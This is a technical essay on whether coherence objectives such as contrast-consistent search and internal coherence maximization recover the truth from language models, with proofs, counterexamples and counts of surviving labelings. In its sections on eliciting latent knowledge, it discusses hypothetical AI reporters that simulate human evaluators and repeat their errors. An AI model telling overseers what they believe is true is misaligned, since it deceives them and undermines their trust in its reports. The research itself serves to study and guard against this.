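# When a coherence objective singles out the truth: formal conditions, proofs and counterexamples

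## What it would mean for coherence to pick out the truth

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers who want one to answer questions reliably usually train it further on labels from people who mark statements or answers as true or false. Some newer methods instead take a set of unlabeled statements and search for the most coherent assignment of "true" and "false", on the theory that the truth is consistent with itself in ways that error usually is not. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation because it aims to draw out what a model has already learned. Whether such a search should end at the truth is partly a mathematical question, which depends on how coherence is defined and how many false assignments are equally coherent.

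### The trouble with human labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe two ways human labels mislead. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and a model trained to write text people rate highly may make errors the raters cannot detect. They argue that bigger models probably won't fix this, because the problem is the training objective rather than the model's capabilities.

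Models can already outperform their evaluators on some ordinary tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. Five human annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, and the labels they supplied as training examples were right only 53.8% of the time. A pretrained model given correct labels reached about 80%. It did as well with labels from internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses no human labels and searches for labels that are mutually predictable and obey simple logical rules. The annotators' labels elicited much less of the model's ability.

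Random slips in human labels do limited harm, because they share no pattern for a model to learn. Systematic errors, which are falsehoods that follow a consistent rule, do more. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that earns the most reward possible under every change of circumstances. They prove that if the evaluator who gives the reward makes mistakes in a learnable pattern, the system must end up giving the evaluator's answers, including the mistaken ones. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point with a list of answers marked right or wrong, one of them marked incorrectly by accident. The rule "Tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" fits every mark, including the mistaken one that "Tell the truth" doesn't fit.

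### Labelings, rules and scores

Suppose there are n statements, each definitely true or false. A labeling ℓ assigns true or false to every statement, so there are 2^n labelings, which is eight for three statements and about 10^301 for a thousand. Exactly one of them, the true labeling ℓ*, matches the facts.

A constraint set C is the set of rules a labeling must obey, such as "a statement and its negation get opposite labels". A labeling that breaks no rule is coherent. Many methods also measure degrees of coherence by giving each labeling a score U(ℓ). The score may depend on the wording of the statements, a model's internal activations or the probabilities it assigns, but never on ℓ*, which nobody running the method knows. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general setup, in which a "deterministic policy" picks one behavior from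 a finite menu in every context. When the menu is just "true" and "false", a policy is a labeling.

Three claims about ℓ* are easy to confuse:

- It is *allowed*: ℓ* breaks no rule in C.
- It is *uniquely preferred*: U(ℓ*) > U(ℓ) for every other labeling ℓ.
- It is *found*: the search that someone actually runs returns ℓ*.

A small example shows that labels can be coherent without being true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond while a human watches through a camera. Suppose that a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the lens. Consider labelling three statements true or false: (A) the diamond is in the vault, (B) a thief has taken the diamond, and (C) the diamond is not in the vault. The labels are coherent if A and C get opposite labels and A and B are not both labelled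 true.

Each labeling loses one point for every rule it breaks. The labeling "false, true, true" also gets a bonus of 2 points, and "true, false, false" gets a bonus of 1 point. These bonuses are invented, and stand in for the softer evidence that a language model might supply. The last column of the table shows where a simple search ends if it starts from that row. At each step, the search changes the one label that raises the score most, and it stops when no single change would raise the score.

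| A: in the vault | B: thief has it | C: not in the vault | Rules broken | Score | Search ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2 | −2 | false, true, true |
| true | true | false | 1 | −1 | true, false, false |
| true | false | true | 1 | −1 | true, false, false |
| true | false | false | 0 | 1 | true, false, false |
| false | true | true | 0 | 2 | false, true, true |
| false | true | false | 1 | −1 | false, true, true |
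| false | false | true | 0 | 0 | false, true, true |
| false | false | false | 1 | −1 | true, false, false |

The correct labeling is "false, true, true". The rules allow this labeling and two others. One of the others, "true, false, false", is what a human who trusts the camera would say. It is also the flip of the truth, with true and false swapped everywhere.

Even the modest claim that the true labeling is coherent can fail, because it requires the rules to be correct. If we add a rule that the diamond is in the vault whenever the camera shows it there, the only coherent labeling left is the false one. Wen and colleagues' rule for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is that two different answers cannot both be true. But one question asks for cities that get less rain than Boston, and labeling two different correct answers true would break the rule.

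With the bonuses as given, the truth is uniquely preferred. Swapping them makes the camera-truster's labeling score highest, even though the truth is exactly as coherent as before. The result therefore depends on where the bonuses come from and why they should favour the facts. If U gives every labeling the same value as its flip, the truth can't be uniquely preferred, because it ties with its own flip.

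A search can also miss the truth even when the truth has the highest score. In the table, the search reaches the truth from four starting points and stops at its lower-scoring flip from the other four. Searches on real datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues call exact maximization infeasible for realistic datasets of more than a thousand examples. They report that starting from random labels on every example often trapped their search in a poor position, so they start from about eight random labels instead. Qiu and colleagues prove that Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks one context and redraws its behavior given all the others, settles under mild conditions into a distribution concentrated on high-scoring policies. Their theorem doesn't establish that high-scoring policies match the truth, which needs a separate argument.

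A search can also land near the truth when its objective does not single the truth out, so high accuracy is weak evidence that an objective prefers the truth. Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads labels off a model's activations, to give a statement and its negation opposite, confident labels. It averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, against 67.2% for a calibrated version of asking the model directly. Yet *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every possible labeling can reach the best possible value of the CCS objective. The two results are compatible because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, their theorems establish that the rival optima exist but not which one a probe will learn. That may depend on the prompt, the model and the optimization algorithm.

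Unique preference is a strict standard. Someone who wants useful labels might accept a weaker property, that every labeling with a near-maximal score agrees with ℓ* on most statements. This property must be proved separately. In the vault example, the two best labelings disagree on every statement.

### Truth, what the model believes and what people believe

A coherent labeling may differ from the true labeling ℓ* and instead match the beliefs of the model or of its human evaluators. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the actual value of the thing in question, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the speaker's beliefs. In their example, an AI that reports the weather can honestly answer "no wind" in a gale if it doesn't know that its wind gauge has jammed. They also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for sufficiently capable systems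 in suitable environments, provided the system is in a position to guess correctly. Outside those conditions, a method that perfectly recovers a model's beliefs will also recover its errors.

A model's output is also distinct from what the model has inferred. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a hypothetical language model that responds "seven years of bad luck" to a question about breaking a mirror, then calls this a superstition when asked whether it is true. The first answer is a likely continuation of the text and gives little evidence of what the model has inferred.

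In a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues called the task of getting at such beliefs *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means training an AI to report what it knows about matters that its evaluators cannot observe. In the vault example, the AI predicts what the camera will show. To predict a steady picture of a diamond after a theft, it must somehow have taken the tampering into account, so in that sense it "knows" about the thief. They don't define knowledge formally, but one informal sign they give is that a feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the AI's predictions by doing so.

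A second component, the reporter, answers questions using the AI's internal state. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters. The *direct translator* converts what the AI has inferred into human terms, while the *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, contrasts them on two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes only in the world where the diamond is safe.

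If evaluators label only the cases they understand and make no mistakes, both reporters fit the labels perfectly. Friedl and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. If the evaluator is always right during training but wrong in some situation outside it, a training strategy that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce one that simulates the evaluator. They call such a system an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

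Their theorem concerns training on feedback, which a coherence objective doesn't use. This removes one reason to expect the human simulator, that human labels reward it. But the human simulator is still a rival, because people's beliefs are fairly coherent too. The annotators in the blog-post experiment never contradicted themselves on the one rule that applied, yet they were wrong on 40% of the test pairs. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist across methods, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and such belief systems will tend to satisfy any consistency checks that knowledge satisfies. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some dishonest way to pass consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They describe their argument as "very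 far from watertight", and it states the open question more than it answers it.

### What might close the gap, and what would settle it

Some false labelings are as coherent as the true one, so every argument that coherence picks out the truth adds an assumption. The most direct assumption is that fewer false labelings will be coherent if we add rules for "and", "or" and "if" to the rule for "not", or link more statements together. Another appeals to simplicity, in the hope that reporting what a model has already inferred is a simpler rule than reproducing human judgment. A third, from Burns and colleagues, is that few other features in a language model are likely to share truth's consistency properties. If so, a little extra information could distinguish truth from those features.

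The remaining kind of assumption concerns how models store knowledge and which training data it came from. Qiu and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they attribute the missing supervision to the pretrained model itself, whose probabilities already reflect its training data. Success then depends on salience, meaning how readily a model or method picks up truth compared with other features of the same data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using statements from a fact-checking website, each with both a factual rating and an unrelated political leaning. Most methods recovered the political leaning, even when the prompt specified factual correctness.

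Some of these assumptions are better supported than others. A condition is proved when a theorem shows that, given its assumptions, the truth outscores every other labeling. The theorem applies to an actual model only to the extent that those assumptions hold for it. A condition supported only by plausible argument or encouraging experiments is a conjecture. A single false labeling, however contrived, refutes a claim that the truth alone scores highest if the labeling meets all the assumptions and scores at least as high as the truth.

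Christiano and colleagues use "counterexample" more loosely. In their method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it would go wrong. This disproves the claim that the strategy always works, but doesn't show how often it would fail. In an experiment, when a search returns a false labeling, the objective may score that labeling above the true one, or the search may have stopped before reaching the higher-scoring true labeling. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to compare its score with that of the true labeling.

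## Negation consistency and the proof that every labeling satisfies it

The simplest rule of coherence is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues built contrast-consistent search (CCS) on the hypothesis that this rule is almost enough to find a model's knowledge. CCS is simple enough that we can work out by hand how its objective ranks the labelings.

### How CCS works

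CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions without answers. It turns each question q into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. For example, x⁺ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ "Are cats mammals? No". The answers can be any two that are mutually exclusive, so a pair made from a film review can end in "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true and the other false. CCS tries to tell which is true from the model's activations φ(x), the numbers a layer of the network computes for a text x.

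The halves of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and a probe could easily pick up the word instead. To prevent this, CCS computes the mean activation μ⁺ of all the "Yes" texts and the mean μ⁻ of all the "No" texts, then subtracts each mean from its own group:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This normalization requires a mix of yes and no answers. If the right answer to every question were yes, every "Yes" text would be true and every "No" text false, so subtracting the means would remove the difference due to truth along with the difference due to the word. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, which takes some knowledge of the labels. The blog post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that CCS may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and demonstrates that imbalance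 can make it fail. On math problems, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected, but surprisingly did about as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect.

The probe converts a normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

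Here θ is a direction in the space of activations and b is a single number. Training adjusts both to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything minimizes it. The confidence loss for that probe is 0.25 per pair. A probe that outputs 0 for everything is also useless and has zero confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1 per pair. A probe that outputs 0.95 for one half of a pair and 0.05 for the other has a total loss of only 0.0025. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, so they choose the run without using labels.

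To answer a question, CCS averages what the two halves imply about "yes":

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

The final classifier puts the question in one group if p̃(q) is above 0.5 and in the other if not. This average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Since σ is increasing and b appears on both sides, this happens exactly when θ·[φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] is positive. The classifier therefore uses only the sign of the difference between the two activations along θ.

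Burns and colleagues had some evidence that the probe was finding something like truth. When they placed a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question, the accuracy of one model's output, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the model's output, so the unusual format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews also averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same task.

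### The truth and its flip

If we reverse the signs of θ and b, every output p becomes 1 − p, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This changes the sign of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 but not its square, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same whenever the two outputs add up to 1. A consistent probe and its flip therefore have equal losses, so CCS can at best sort the answers into two groups without indicating which group is true.

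Burns and colleagues tried both ways of naming the two groups "true" and "false" on each test set and reported the better accuracy. Wen and colleagues did the same in their comparison with CCS, and Canavan and colleagues also used the correct labels to choose which group to call true. This uses one bit of information from the labels, so no score can fall below 50%. Random guessing on 400 questions, the usual size of a test set in the original experiments, would average about 52% under this rule. Burns and colleagues suggest that statements joined by "and" could determine which group is true without labels, which adds rules beyond negation.

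*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes the same obstacle in learning theory, which studies what a learner can eventually work out from an endless stream of examples. Suppose A and B are infinite sets with no members in common, and the learner has to decide which is the target. If every example comes from the target, the first one is enough to identify it. But if each example is an unordered pair, with one member inside the target and one outside it, the stream {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, … is a correct presentation of either set, so more data never helps. The true and false halves of a set of contrast pairs are two such sets.

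If the flip were the only rival, one trustworthy label would be enough to remove it. There are many more.

### Two theorems about the loss

In their first theorem, Farquhar and colleagues take an arbitrary function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the correct answer, the opinion of a stranger or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The theorem states that this probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and that its averaged prediction p̃(q) equals h(q). Both claims follow by substitution. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}², which is 0 because h is 0 or 1. The total loss is therefore 0, and a sum of squares can't be lower. The averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

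Three questions are enough to illustrate how different labelings can satisfy negation consistency. Suppose one probe gives the correct answers and another answers yes whenever the question begins with "Is".

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | "Is" probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
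| Is grass green? | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The second probe labels "cats are mammals" false and the false sum true, but each of its pairs still contains one 1 and one 0, which is all the loss measures. The same is true of the other six ways to answer the three questions. In general, n questions give 2n statements, which can be labeled in 4^n ways. The negation rule eliminates all but 2^n of these labelings. The true labeling is one of those that remain, and they all have the same minimum CCS loss.

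A real CCS probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid σ only approaches those values. The second theorem therefore covers probes with outputs in between. Given any probe p and any yes/no function g of the questions, we can construct a probe p′ with exactly the same loss as p that answers every question as g does.

For this proof Farquhar and colleagues first correct a quirk in the confidence loss, which is low when an output is near 0 but not when both outputs are near 1. If a probe must give the same output k to every text, the original total is (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4 rather than at 0.5. They replace the confidence loss with a symmetric version:

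min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The construction then goes question by question. Where p already gives the answer that g gives, p′ copies p. Where the answers differ, p′ outputs 1 − p(x⁺) for the first half and 1 − p(x⁻) for the second. On those questions p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 changes sign, so the consistency loss is unchanged. The four numbers in the symmetric confidence loss trade places, so their minimum is unchanged too. The averaged prediction goes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer. (An average of exactly 0.5 is an exception, since it has no opposite side to move to.)

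Suppose p outputs 0.8 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 for "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01, the symmetric confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the averaged prediction is 0.75, so the answer is yes. The altered probe outputs 0.2 and 0.7. Its losses are the same, but its averaged prediction is 0.25, so the answer is no.

The result also holds for the original loss. Swapping the two outputs, so that the halves get 0.3 and 0.8, also reverses the answer without changing the original loss.

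The second theorem also shows that a labeling with nearly the best loss need not be mostly true. For any probe and any other set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss. Both proofs work because CCS scores each pair separately and treats its two halves alike, so the loss does not depend on how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another.

### Which labeling a real search finds

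The probes in these theorems can be any functions of the texts, whereas CCS uses a linear probe. To reproduce a pattern of answers h, a linear probe needs a single direction θ along which the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) is positive for exactly the questions where h is 1. Many patterns have no such direction, and even when one exists, training may find a different one. CCS could therefore find knowledge for reasons other than its loss, such as the structure of the model's activations.

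Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the IMDb collection of film reviews and the language model Chinchilla-70B. The ordinary prompt gave a review and ended with a statement that its sentiment was "positive" or "negative". In the modified prompt, they added "Banana" after that statement for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, using the same word in both texts of a contrast pair. They ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS means 50 different starting points for the probe.

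A probe that responded only to "Shed" would give both halves of a pair the same output, resulting in a loss of at least 0.2 per pair. To sort the reviews by the added word at low loss, a probe has to give high outputs when "positive" appears with "Shed" and when "negative" appears with "Banana". This is the probe from the first theorem, with h equal to 1 for "Shed".

With the ordinary prompt, CCS and the other unsupervised methods classified sentiment accurately. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). In a substantial number of CCS runs, the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. So linear probes can express at least one irrelevant labeling from the theorem, and ordinary training can find it. The activations still encoded sentiment, since a probe trained on correct labels performed well.

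A smaller model, T5-11B, gave similar results on the film reviews and on a set of reading questions. On DBpedia, where the task is to pick the topic of a text, CCS with Chinchilla sometimes found the right topic and sometimes the random word. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, though some of its CCS probes also learned the random word. The feature CCS finds thus depends on which one is most salient in a given model and dataset.

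Because nobody would add "Banana" to real data, Farquhar and colleagues also tested inserting either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although the probe may only have detected whether the word describing her opinion matched the last word of the text.

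### How much the consistency rule contributes

If salience decides the outcome, a method that directly finds the most salient difference should do about as well as CCS. Principal component analysis (PCA) is such a method, since it finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and classified each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. This is the same kind of classifier as CCS, with θ chosen differently.

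Burns and colleagues found that PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. They read the small gap between the two unsupervised methods as a sign that truth is salient in language models. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the consistency condition has little effect, because CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, and because PCA also separated "Banana" from "Shed".

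That conclusion needs some qualification, because PCA on contrast pairs has a form of negation consistency built in. Let a and b be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. PCA picks the direction with the largest average of

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

The first two terms are large when both positions are far from zero, much as the confidence loss requires. The last term is large when the two halves fall on opposite sides of zero, as the consistency loss requires. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives this decomposition, citing earlier work. The similarity between CCS and PCA therefore shows that the particular CCS loss adds little once one has contrast pairs, but not that comparing a statement with its negation is useless.

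Schouten and Bloem also found cases where the two methods differ in accuracy. They used Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, and read its activations either at the answer word or at the period after it. At the answer word, PCA and CCS were both 99% accurate on statements about which country a city is in. At the period, CCS was still 98% accurate, but PCA fell to 51% because the direction of greatest variation was no longer related to truth. The direction of second-greatest variation gave 97%.

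Their tests of the separate loss terms gave stronger evidence against the original idea. They trained probes with one term at a time and compared them with full CCS over 30 seeds. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 93% with the full loss, 94% with the confidence term alone, and 67% with the consistency term alone. On the city statements, the figures were 99%, 98% and 70%. They had expected the confidence term only to prevent the solution in which every output is 0.5, but preventing it by other means didn't make up for removing the term. They found that the term pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. A direction with almost no variation can look perfectly consistent just because both halves of every pair lie close to zero.

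### Attempts to repair or replace the loss

Soon after CCS appeared, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) proposed a new loss called midpoint-displacement. With one setting of its adjustable parameter, the loss produced probes with nearly the same weights as CCS, and with a better setting it seemed somewhat more accurate.

Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative, so that the two halves of a pair nearly cancel along a direction in which the activations vary widely. One version of their replacement method amounts to choosing the direction of fixed length that makes the sum of the products ab over all pairs as negative as possible. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. This version matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable and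 fell between the best and worst CCS runs on the others.

The new objective still does not favor the truth. If we change the signs of both a and b for any set of questions, every product ab stays the same while the answers to those questions reverse. The argument behind the second theorem therefore still applies, and any preference for the truth must come from restricting the labeling to a single direction in the model's activations.

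The COPA dataset shows what can happen under that restriction. Each item describes an event, such as a bar closing, and offers two sentences, one of which is the more likely cause or effect. Schouten and Bloem's best-scoring direction answered about 53% of the items correctly. They read the items that lay farthest out along it and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second-best direction answered 70% correctly, slightly above the best CCS run at 68%. The method's ranking of all the directions gives a useful warning in such cases, because the top one doesn't score clearly above the rest. But Schouten and Bloem had to inspect examples and check against correct labels to learn which direction tracked the right answers.

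*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS and keeps both terms of its loss. The ICM search of Wen and colleagues uses a different objective and beat CCS on all three benchmarks where they compared the two. ICM scored 77.0% against 67.0% on grade-school math, 90.9% against 63.0% on TruthfulQA, and 68.0% against 53.0% on judging which of two responses is better. The comparison favored CCS by using its best layer and the better direction.

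CCS remains sensitive to salience in newer models. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each math problem, after adding an irrelevant feature to one randomly chosen solution. When the feature was a character's agreement with the solution, most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. They suggest that the character's agreement had the largest effect because it was the most salient of the three features to the model.

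## Adding more logical constraints and counting the labelings left

Negation consistency leaves 2^n labelings of n questions because the rule applies to each question separately. An obvious remedy is to add rules that link the labels of different statements. For example, "Cats are mammals and grass is green" must be false if either half is false. With enough of these rules, perhaps only the true labeling will satisfy them all.

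### Finding a concept by its relations

Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of alignment researchers, turned this idea into a general method in a blog post. A researcher picks a concept, writes down relations that it satisfies, and turns each relation into a loss that is small when the relation holds. The researcher then searches a model's features for one with a low total loss. A feature here is a quantity that is simple to compute from the model's activations, such as their position along some direction. CCS is the case where the concept is truth and the relations cover only a statement and its negation.

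The method resembles Ramsification, a way of giving meaning to the undefined terms of a theory. Hänni uses a toy theory: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." Ramsification gives "electron" and "charge" whatever meanings make the theory as true as possible. But some convoluted meanings will probably fit the theory very well without being the natural ones. Hänni therefore considers only features that a trained model has learned because they were useful, hoping that many of them are natural concepts.

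A search with too few relations may settle on something else that fits them, but using too many may introduce a false assumption about the model's concepts, and then no feature will fit. Hänni presented the framework before running any new experiments with it.

### From negation to full logic

For truth, the natural extension is to require every rule of inference to hold. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that P and "if P then Q" together imply Q. A labeling breaks it by calling the first two true and Q false. If t is a label between 0 and 1, the rule becomes an equation:

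min{t(P), t(if P then Q), 1 − t(Q)} = 0

The left side is 1 in the forbidden case and 0 for every other combination of definite labels, so it can serve as a loss.

A labeling of every sentence in a logical language is fully coherent if, in some possible world, the sentences labeled true are exactly the ones that hold. Hänni notes that this is equivalent to meeting three simpler conditions: each sentence and its negation get opposite labels, the axioms are labeled true, and no rule of inference leads from premises labeled true to a conclusion labeled false.

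The equivalence can fail when the labeling covers only some sentences. Suppose the set contains just "P or Q", "P or not Q", "not P or Q" and "not P or not Q", all labeled true. None is the negation of another, and no rule can combine them with P or with Q because neither is in the set. Yet no possible world makes all four true. The rules expose the contradiction only if we add P, Q and their negations.

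Beliefs also come in degrees. A set of probabilities is coherent if some distribution over possible worlds produces it, so that each statement's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Hänni cites a theorem that this holds exactly when the probabilities meet three conditions:

- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any statements φ and ψ.
- Every logical truth, and every axiom, has probability 1.
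- Every contradiction has probability 0.

The case of three basic statements, A, B and C, shows why these conditions are enough. The first condition lets us split φ according to whether A is true, then B, then C. Each piece is the conjunction of φ with a full description of one world. If φ is false in that world, the piece is a contradiction and has probability 0. Otherwise it has the same probability as the world. P(φ) is therefore the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where φ is true.

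These conditions are hard to apply in ordinary language because "P and Q", "if P then Q" and "Q, supposing P" can be difficult to tell apart. Hänni suggests it may be better to use a limited set of rules on carefully chosen sentences, such as statements that a famous building's height lies between two values.

### The shape of coherent beliefs

Hess and Levine (2024) describe the same condition geometrically in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. They treat a list of n probabilities as a point in n-dimensional space. Each possible world is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the coherent lists are the weighted averages of these points. The coherent lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, with a possible world at every corner.

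In one of their examples, the three events are "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy". The possible worlds are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which are the corners of a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to four inequalities:

- P(warm and rainy) ≥ 0
- P(warm and rainy) ≤ P(warm)
- P(warm and rainy) ≤ P(rainy)
- P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1

The incoherence of a set of beliefs is then its distance from the polytope under a chosen measure. Hess and Levine show that, for a single event and its complement, one such measure gives exactly the consistency term of the CCS loss. The same definition extends that term to any number of related events.

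Hess and Levine restate a theorem that gives a good reason to reduce incoherence. If a scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe, an incoherent forecaster would score better by switching to a particular coherent forecast, no matter what happens. But the theorem doesn't rank coherent forecasts against each other, and someone who is certain every day that it will be warm and rainy is coherent.

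A distance of zero also doesn't require any commitment, since a forecast in the middle of the polytope is coherent. CCS has a confidence term for this reason, and Hess and Levine suggest several generalizations of it. One penalizes the entropy, or uncertainty, of the most uncertain distribution over worlds that matches the beliefs. The corners are the only points where this penalty and the incoherence are both zero. The combined objective therefore has one perfect solution for each possible world, and the actual world ties with all the others.

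Another suggestion is to reward beliefs for being far from the least decisive ones. This can break the tie, but not in favor of the truth. In the weather example, the least decisive beliefs are (½, ½, ¼), which give all four worlds equal weight. The squared distance from there to (1, 1, 1) is ¼ + ¼ + 9/16 = 17/16, while each of the other corners is at 9/16. If the objective rewards squared distance, "warm and rainy" therefore scores highest whatever the weather. This happens only because "warm and rainy" is true in fewer worlds than "warm" or "rainy", so believing it is further from indifference.

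### How many labelings survive

Suppose that A, B and C are logically independent, so they can have any combination of truth values. Each of the eight combinations is a possible world. "And", "or" and "not" can combine the three statements into infinitely many sentences, but sentences that are true in the same worlds express the same proposition. There is one proposition for each set of worlds, so there are 2^8 = 256 propositions.

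Without logical constraints, these 256 propositions have 2^256 labelings, or about 10^77. Requiring each proposition and its negation to have opposite labels leaves 2^128 labelings, or about 3 × 10^38, because the propositions form 128 such pairs. Requiring full logical consistency leaves eight, one for each possible world, because the labels of A, B and C determine all the others.

The reduction is this large only because adding the other 253 propositions created a huge number of new labelings, which the rules then removed. A, B and C had eight labelings to begin with, and they still have eight. In general, full logic leaves 2^n labelings for n independent statements, as many as negation alone leaves for n questions.

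The rules for "and" eliminate the flip, which negation can't do. Suppose that A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. The flip makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which is impossible. The flip breaks the rule only when the two halves differ in truth value. If both are true, for example, all three labels flip to false, which the rule allows. "A and not A" always has one true half and one false half, so including it is enough to eliminate the flip. Burns and colleagues were therefore right that conjunctions could distinguish the true group from the false one. But eliminating the flip doesn't eliminate the labeling that is wrong only about A and everything that depends on A.

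Some richer rules don't even eliminate the flip. Ten items give 90 statements of the form "X is better than Y". If exactly one of "X is better than Y" and "Y is better than X" must be true, there are 45 free choices and 2^45 labelings, about 35 trillion. Adding transitivity, which requires X to be better than Z whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, leaves one labeling per ranking, or 10! = 3,628,800. The reverse of the correct ranking is one of them, because "worse than" obeys the same rules as "better than".

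Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. Suppose there are q questions with m possible answers each, and at most one answer to each question can be true. For each question, a labeling can then mark one answer true or none, so (m + 1)^q labelings remain. For 100 questions with four answers each, that is 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69. One of these labelings marks every answer false. Requiring exactly one true answer per question would rule it out but still leave 4^100 labelings. ICM uses rules as simple as these, so any preference it has for the truth must come from mutual predictability.

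Hänni's building heights are a more favorable case. If the possible heights are divided into ten bands, there are 55 statements of the form "the height lies in bands i through j", where i and j may be equal. Requiring the height to fall in exactly one band leaves only ten of the 2^55 labelings.

| Statements | Rules | Labelings before | Labelings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 propositions built from three independent statements | negation | 2^256 | 2^128 |
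| the same 256 propositions | full logic | 2^256 | 8 |
| 90 comparisons of ten items | one of each opposite pair is true | 2^90 | 2^45 |
| the same 90 comparisons | the same, plus transitivity | 2^90 | 10! |
| m answers to each of q questions | no two answers to a question are both true | 2^(mq) | (m + 1)^q |
| 55 height ranges for one building | the height is in exactly one of ten bands | 2^55 | 10 |

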